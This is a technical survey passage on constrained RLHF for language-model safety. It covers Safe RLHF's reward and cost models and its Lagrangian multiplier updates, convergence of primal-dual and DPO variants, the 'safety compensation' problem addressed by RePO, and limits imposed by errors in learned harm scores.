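*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. *BeaverTails* (2023), by an overlapping team, describes an early run of the method. Paid annotators marked each answer as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories such as violence and privacy violations. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the safety rankings, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

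Under the reward model, people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The cost model uses the same formula, with costs in place of rewards, for the probability that people judge y more harmful than y′. Comparisons determine only differences between costs, but a limit needs a zero point, which the safe and harmful labels supply. At a cost of 0, an annotator is equally likely to give either label.

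Training alternates between the two players. The language model takes a step that increases r − λc, divided by 1 + λ to keep the steps a similar size. The multiplier then changes according to

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + αλ_k(V_c(π_k) − b),

with a moving average of recent cost scores in place of V_c(π_k). This rule keeps λ positive but makes it slow to recover from a low value. With α = 0.04 and an average overrun of 3, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.13, but from 0.1 only to 0.101. The regret bound for online gradient descent doesn't cover this rule, because the multiplier player's loss is not convex in ln λ when the policy exceeds the limit.

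Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that made the latest model misbehave and trained new reward and cost models on its answers. The limit b was 0 in the first round and −3 after that. Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In direct human comparisons, the final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

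The team also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one aim for the other, while weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adaptive multiplier did. Later work has kept much of this design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same alternating updates for models that also process images, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its algorithm on the same objective with the team's published reward and cost models.

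### The best response in closed form

For a fixed multiplier, the policy player can solve the problem for each prompt separately. Write s(y) = r(x,y) − λc(x,y) and define

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(s(y)/β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(s(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives s(y) = β log(π_λ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z_λ(x). If we substitute this into the payoff for prompt x, leaving out the constant λb, we get

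Σ_y π(y|x)[s(y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = β log Z_λ(x) − β KL(π‖π_λ).

The divergence on the right is zero if π = π_λ and positive otherwise, so π_λ is the only best response.

For example, suppose the starting model gives two answers with equal probability. One has reward 1 and cost 1, and the other has reward 0 and cost 0. Let β = 1 and b = 0.25. The best response gives the harmful answer with probability

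p = e^(1−λ) / (e^(1−λ) + 1).

With λ = 0 this is 0.73. It falls to 0.25 when e^(1−λ) = 1/3, so λ* = 1 + ln 3, or about 2.10. For other values of β the multiplier is 1 + β ln 3, which approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The constrained optimum is the only best response to λ* here, unlike in the earlier one-state example, so the developer doesn't need a mixture of models. Training with a fixed weight of λ* should therefore work as well as adjusting the multiplier. The fixed weights in Dai and colleagues' test may not have included λ*, or training may have stopped before reaching the best response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of an adaptive multiplier.

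Safe RLHF instead adds half of the drift penalty to the reward and half to the cost, so the penalty's effective weight is β(1 + λ)/2, which rises with the multiplier λ. In the example, the odds of the harmful answer are then exp(2(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)), which never fall below e^(−2) however large λ becomes. The probability of the harmful answer therefore stays above 0.119, so the policy could not meet a limit of 0.1. Safe RLHF used β = 0.1, which would make this floor negligible in the example.

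With the closed form, we can also find the multiplier without training a model. The highest payoff at λ is

D(λ) = β × (average of log Z_λ(x) over prompts) + λb,

and λ* minimises this convex function of one variable. In the example, D(λ*) is 0.119. The constrained optimum has the same value, since it earns a reward of 0.25 and pays a drift penalty of 0.131. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the starting model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

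Z_λ depends only on the starting model's answers and their scores, so a developer can estimate it from samples, but rare answers can dominate the estimate. With β = 0.1, an answer whose s is 1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 (e^10) times the weight.

### Oscillation and the last model

If the policy player computes its exact best response, the drift penalty can prevent oscillation. The average cost of π_λ falls smoothly as λ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β. In the example, this rate is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19 at the optimum. A multiplier that starts at 0 and takes gradient steps of size 1 rises towards 2.10 without crossing it, and near the end the remaining distance to 2.10 shrinks by 19% per round. The drift penalty acts like the entropy term in the earlier damping methods, but it causes no bias because it is part of the problem being solved.

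Real training takes only small steps towards the best response, so oscillation is still possible. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two answers. The riskier answer's reward is higher by 1, and its probability is capped at 0.3, which is also its probability under the starting model. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary method fails to converge.

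The players' step sizes and the order of their moves determine whether they approach the saddle point. Suppose both players take natural-gradient steps, which here are gradient steps on the log-odds of the two answers. If they move at the same time with step sizes of 0.6, their distance from the saddle point grows by about 2% per round once they are near it. If both step sizes are below about 0.24, they spiral inwards. They also spiral inwards at 0.6 if the multiplier player waits for the new policy before moving, as in Safe RLHF.

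Li and colleagues use a form of the optimistic updates described earlier. Each round has four steps.

1. The policy player computes a trial policy from the previous trial multiplier.
2. The multiplier player computes a trial multiplier from the cost of the previous trial policy.
3. The policy player makes its actual update using the new trial multiplier.
4. The multiplier player makes its actual update using the new trial policy.

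The sum of the KL divergence from the optimum to the latest policy and the squared error of the multiplier provably shrinks by a constant factor per round. The proof assumes bounded scores, the existence of a policy that strictly satisfies every constraint, and a starting model that gives every answer a probability of at least p_min. It also requires exact updates to the probability of every answer to every prompt.

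For neural networks, Li and colleagues prove only that the latest policy approaches a neighbourhood of the optimum. They assume that each parameter update is close to the exact one, which is hard to check for a large model. The update errors also accumulate. If the distance to the optimum shrinks by a factor ρ per round, the bound multiplies the error term by up to 2/(1 − ρ), which is 200 for ρ = 0.99.

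The experiment with Alpaca-7B tested a simpler version, in which only the multiplier's update was optimistic. The optimistic method met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary one ended up less safe. But the team chose large steps to make the ordinary method unstable. Compared with Safe RLHF, the learning rate was about five times as large for the language model and at least 12 times as large for the multiplier. The test shows that the optimistic method tolerates large steps better, but a well-tuned ordinary method might have been stable too.

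### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves the closed form for the reward. If a model π_r is the best response to the reward r alone, then r(x,y) equals β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so a developer can fit π_r directly to people's comparisons of answers without a separate reward model.

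Constrained problems need one more step, because nobody has collected comparisons based on r − λc. An earlier method, described in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), creates such comparisons using trained reward and cost models. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid those models by rearranging the formula:

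c(x,y) − c(x,y′) = (β/λ)[log(π_r(y|x)/π_λ(y|x)) − log(π_r(y′|x)/π_λ(y′|x))].

In the two-answer example, π_r gives the harmful answer with probability 0.73 and π_λ with probability 0.25. The bracket is 2.10, and dividing it by λ* = 2.10 gives the correct cost difference of 1. The algorithm first trains π_r on the helpfulness comparisons. Then, in each round k, it fits π_k to the harm comparisons using this formula, estimates the average cost of π_k, and takes a gradient step on the multiplier. It outputs a model drawn at random from π_1, …, π_K. Training saves memory because it requires two language models instead of a language model, a reward model and a cost model.

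The algorithm estimates an answer's cost from the judgments of M people on whether it is harmful. If a fraction q say yes, the estimated cost is ln(q/(1 − q)). This requires many people per answer, because the estimate is infinite if they all agree. At a true cost of −3, each person calls the answer harmful with probability 4.7%, so ten people would all call it safe 62% of the time.

The theorem assumes Slater's condition and a known ρ at least as large as the standard bound on λ*. The multiplier's cap of 2ρ is high enough to avoid the failures described earlier. If the multiplier starts at ρ and costs lie between −C and C, the reward loss is of order ρC/√K + B and the constraint violation is of order C/√K + B/ρ. B contains the errors from estimating costs and from learning scores from comparisons, which more rounds do not remove.

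B is very large for language because the proof treats each pair of a prompt and an answer as a separate entry in a table, and B contains the square root of the number of pairs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible ten-token answers. B also contains the factor e^C + e^(−C) + 2, which is about 22,000 for C = 10. A second algorithm collects new comparisons as it runs, so its bound doesn't depend on how well the original data cover the possible answers, but it still depends on the number of pairs. Du and colleagues leave the theory for neural networks to future work because the problem is no longer convex in the network's parameters.

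In the experiments, versions with fixed multipliers from 1 to 4 already did well. Those with multipliers of 2 or more scored better than most rival methods on the Safe RLHF test prompts, though not as well as Safe RLHF's final model, which needs much more memory. An adaptive version started from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and ran for 20 more steps, using a published cost model because asking people is expensive. Du and colleagues report that the adaptive steps improved performance considerably.

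The paper's own tables raise doubts about that result. Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 increased the measured average cost from 3.05 to 4.54, a change about 300 times as large. At the constrained optimum, the average cost should rise by about as much as the limit. The evaluation used a different cost model from training, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and the runs had probably not converged. At 1.495, the limit the team chose, the helpfulness score was −9.96 and the average cost was 3.05. The version with a fixed multiplier of 3 did better on both measures in the same test, with a helpfulness score of 0.14 and an average cost of −10.60.

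### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They replaced this with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the safety of every possible answer. As a result, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. If refusals have a cost of −20 and harmful answers a cost of 5, a model can give harmful answers 80% of the time, refuse the rest of the time, and still have an average cost of zero. Last-iterate convergence does not prevent this, because the offsetting happens within a single model, not between training episodes.

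Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and show that it happens in practice. They tested a published Safe RLHF model whose average cost was −12.50, far below the limit of zero, and found that 9.4% of its answers still had a positive cost.

RePO penalises only the positive part of each answer's cost, [c(x,y)]₊, so safe answers don't offset harmful ones. The penalty weight λ rises whenever the model gives harmful answers and never falls. Starting from the same Alpaca-7B model as Safe RLHF, RePO reduced the share of answers with a positive cost to 3.9% and was also more helpful. RePO was trained with the same cost model used to measure this share, but GPT-4 also judged 72% of its answers safe on a largely different set of prompts, compared with 51% for Safe RLHF.

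Peng and colleagues point out that strong duality is likely to fail for their stricter constraint, since no policy can satisfy it strictly. A finite penalty was enough to handle the same difficulty in the reset-free problem. It is not enough with a drift penalty, because the best response then assigns a positive probability to every answer the starting model might give. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 10 still leaves the harmful answer a probability of about 0.0001. Because RePO caps λ, it can make harmful answers rare but cannot rule them out.

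Another approach is to limit how often failures happen. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) study fine-tuning on a new task, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. For each test prompt, they measure how much less likely the model has become to give a known safe answer. They require this loss to exceed a threshold τ on at most a fraction α of prompts, and they prove that limiting the average loss does not ensure this. For example, an average loss of 1 can mean a loss of 10 on a tenth of the prompts.

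The fraction jumps whenever a prompt crosses the threshold, so gradient methods cannot optimise it directly. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smoother upper bound. Before each training step, they calculate the smallest correction that keeps this bound under control, so they need no multiplier that carries over between steps. In their main experiments, the bound for a prompt with loss z is max{1 + 10(z − 0.1), 0}, or 10[z]₊, so the method, like RePO, limits an average of positive parts. The method did better than seven other defences on three models from the Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.1 families, even though half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

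Sampling error is a separate problem, because a model can meet the limit on the training prompts and exceed it on others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for not guaranteeing how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and instead requires the constraint to hold with high probability.

### When the harm score is wrong

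Low regret in the game guarantees only that the learned harm score stays under the limit. If the cost model underestimates the final policy's harm by ε on average, the true average can exceed the limit by ε, however well both players do. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or harmful and correctly ranked 70% of pairs by harm. Training also changes the language model's answers, so the cost model's accuracy on the old answers may not carry over to the new ones.

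Dai and colleagues' main safeguard is training a new cost model on fresh answers in each round. They also recommend checking prompts and answers separately once the language model is in use. Human evaluators judged 2.45% of its answers harmful. This measurement does not depend on the cost model, but it covers only the paper's own evaluation prompts.

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use no learned scores. In each round, people compare the model's conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness and judge whether single conversations are harmless. The algorithms use the frequencies of these answers to estimate both players' updates. They also handle conversations of any length, whereas Safe RLHF covers only single replies. Liu and colleagues prove convergence to the global optimum, but only when there are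 finitely many states and actions and the policies can represent every possible set of action probabilities. The proof also assumes a known formula that links people's judgements to the underlying scores, so an error in that formula would again distort the constraint.
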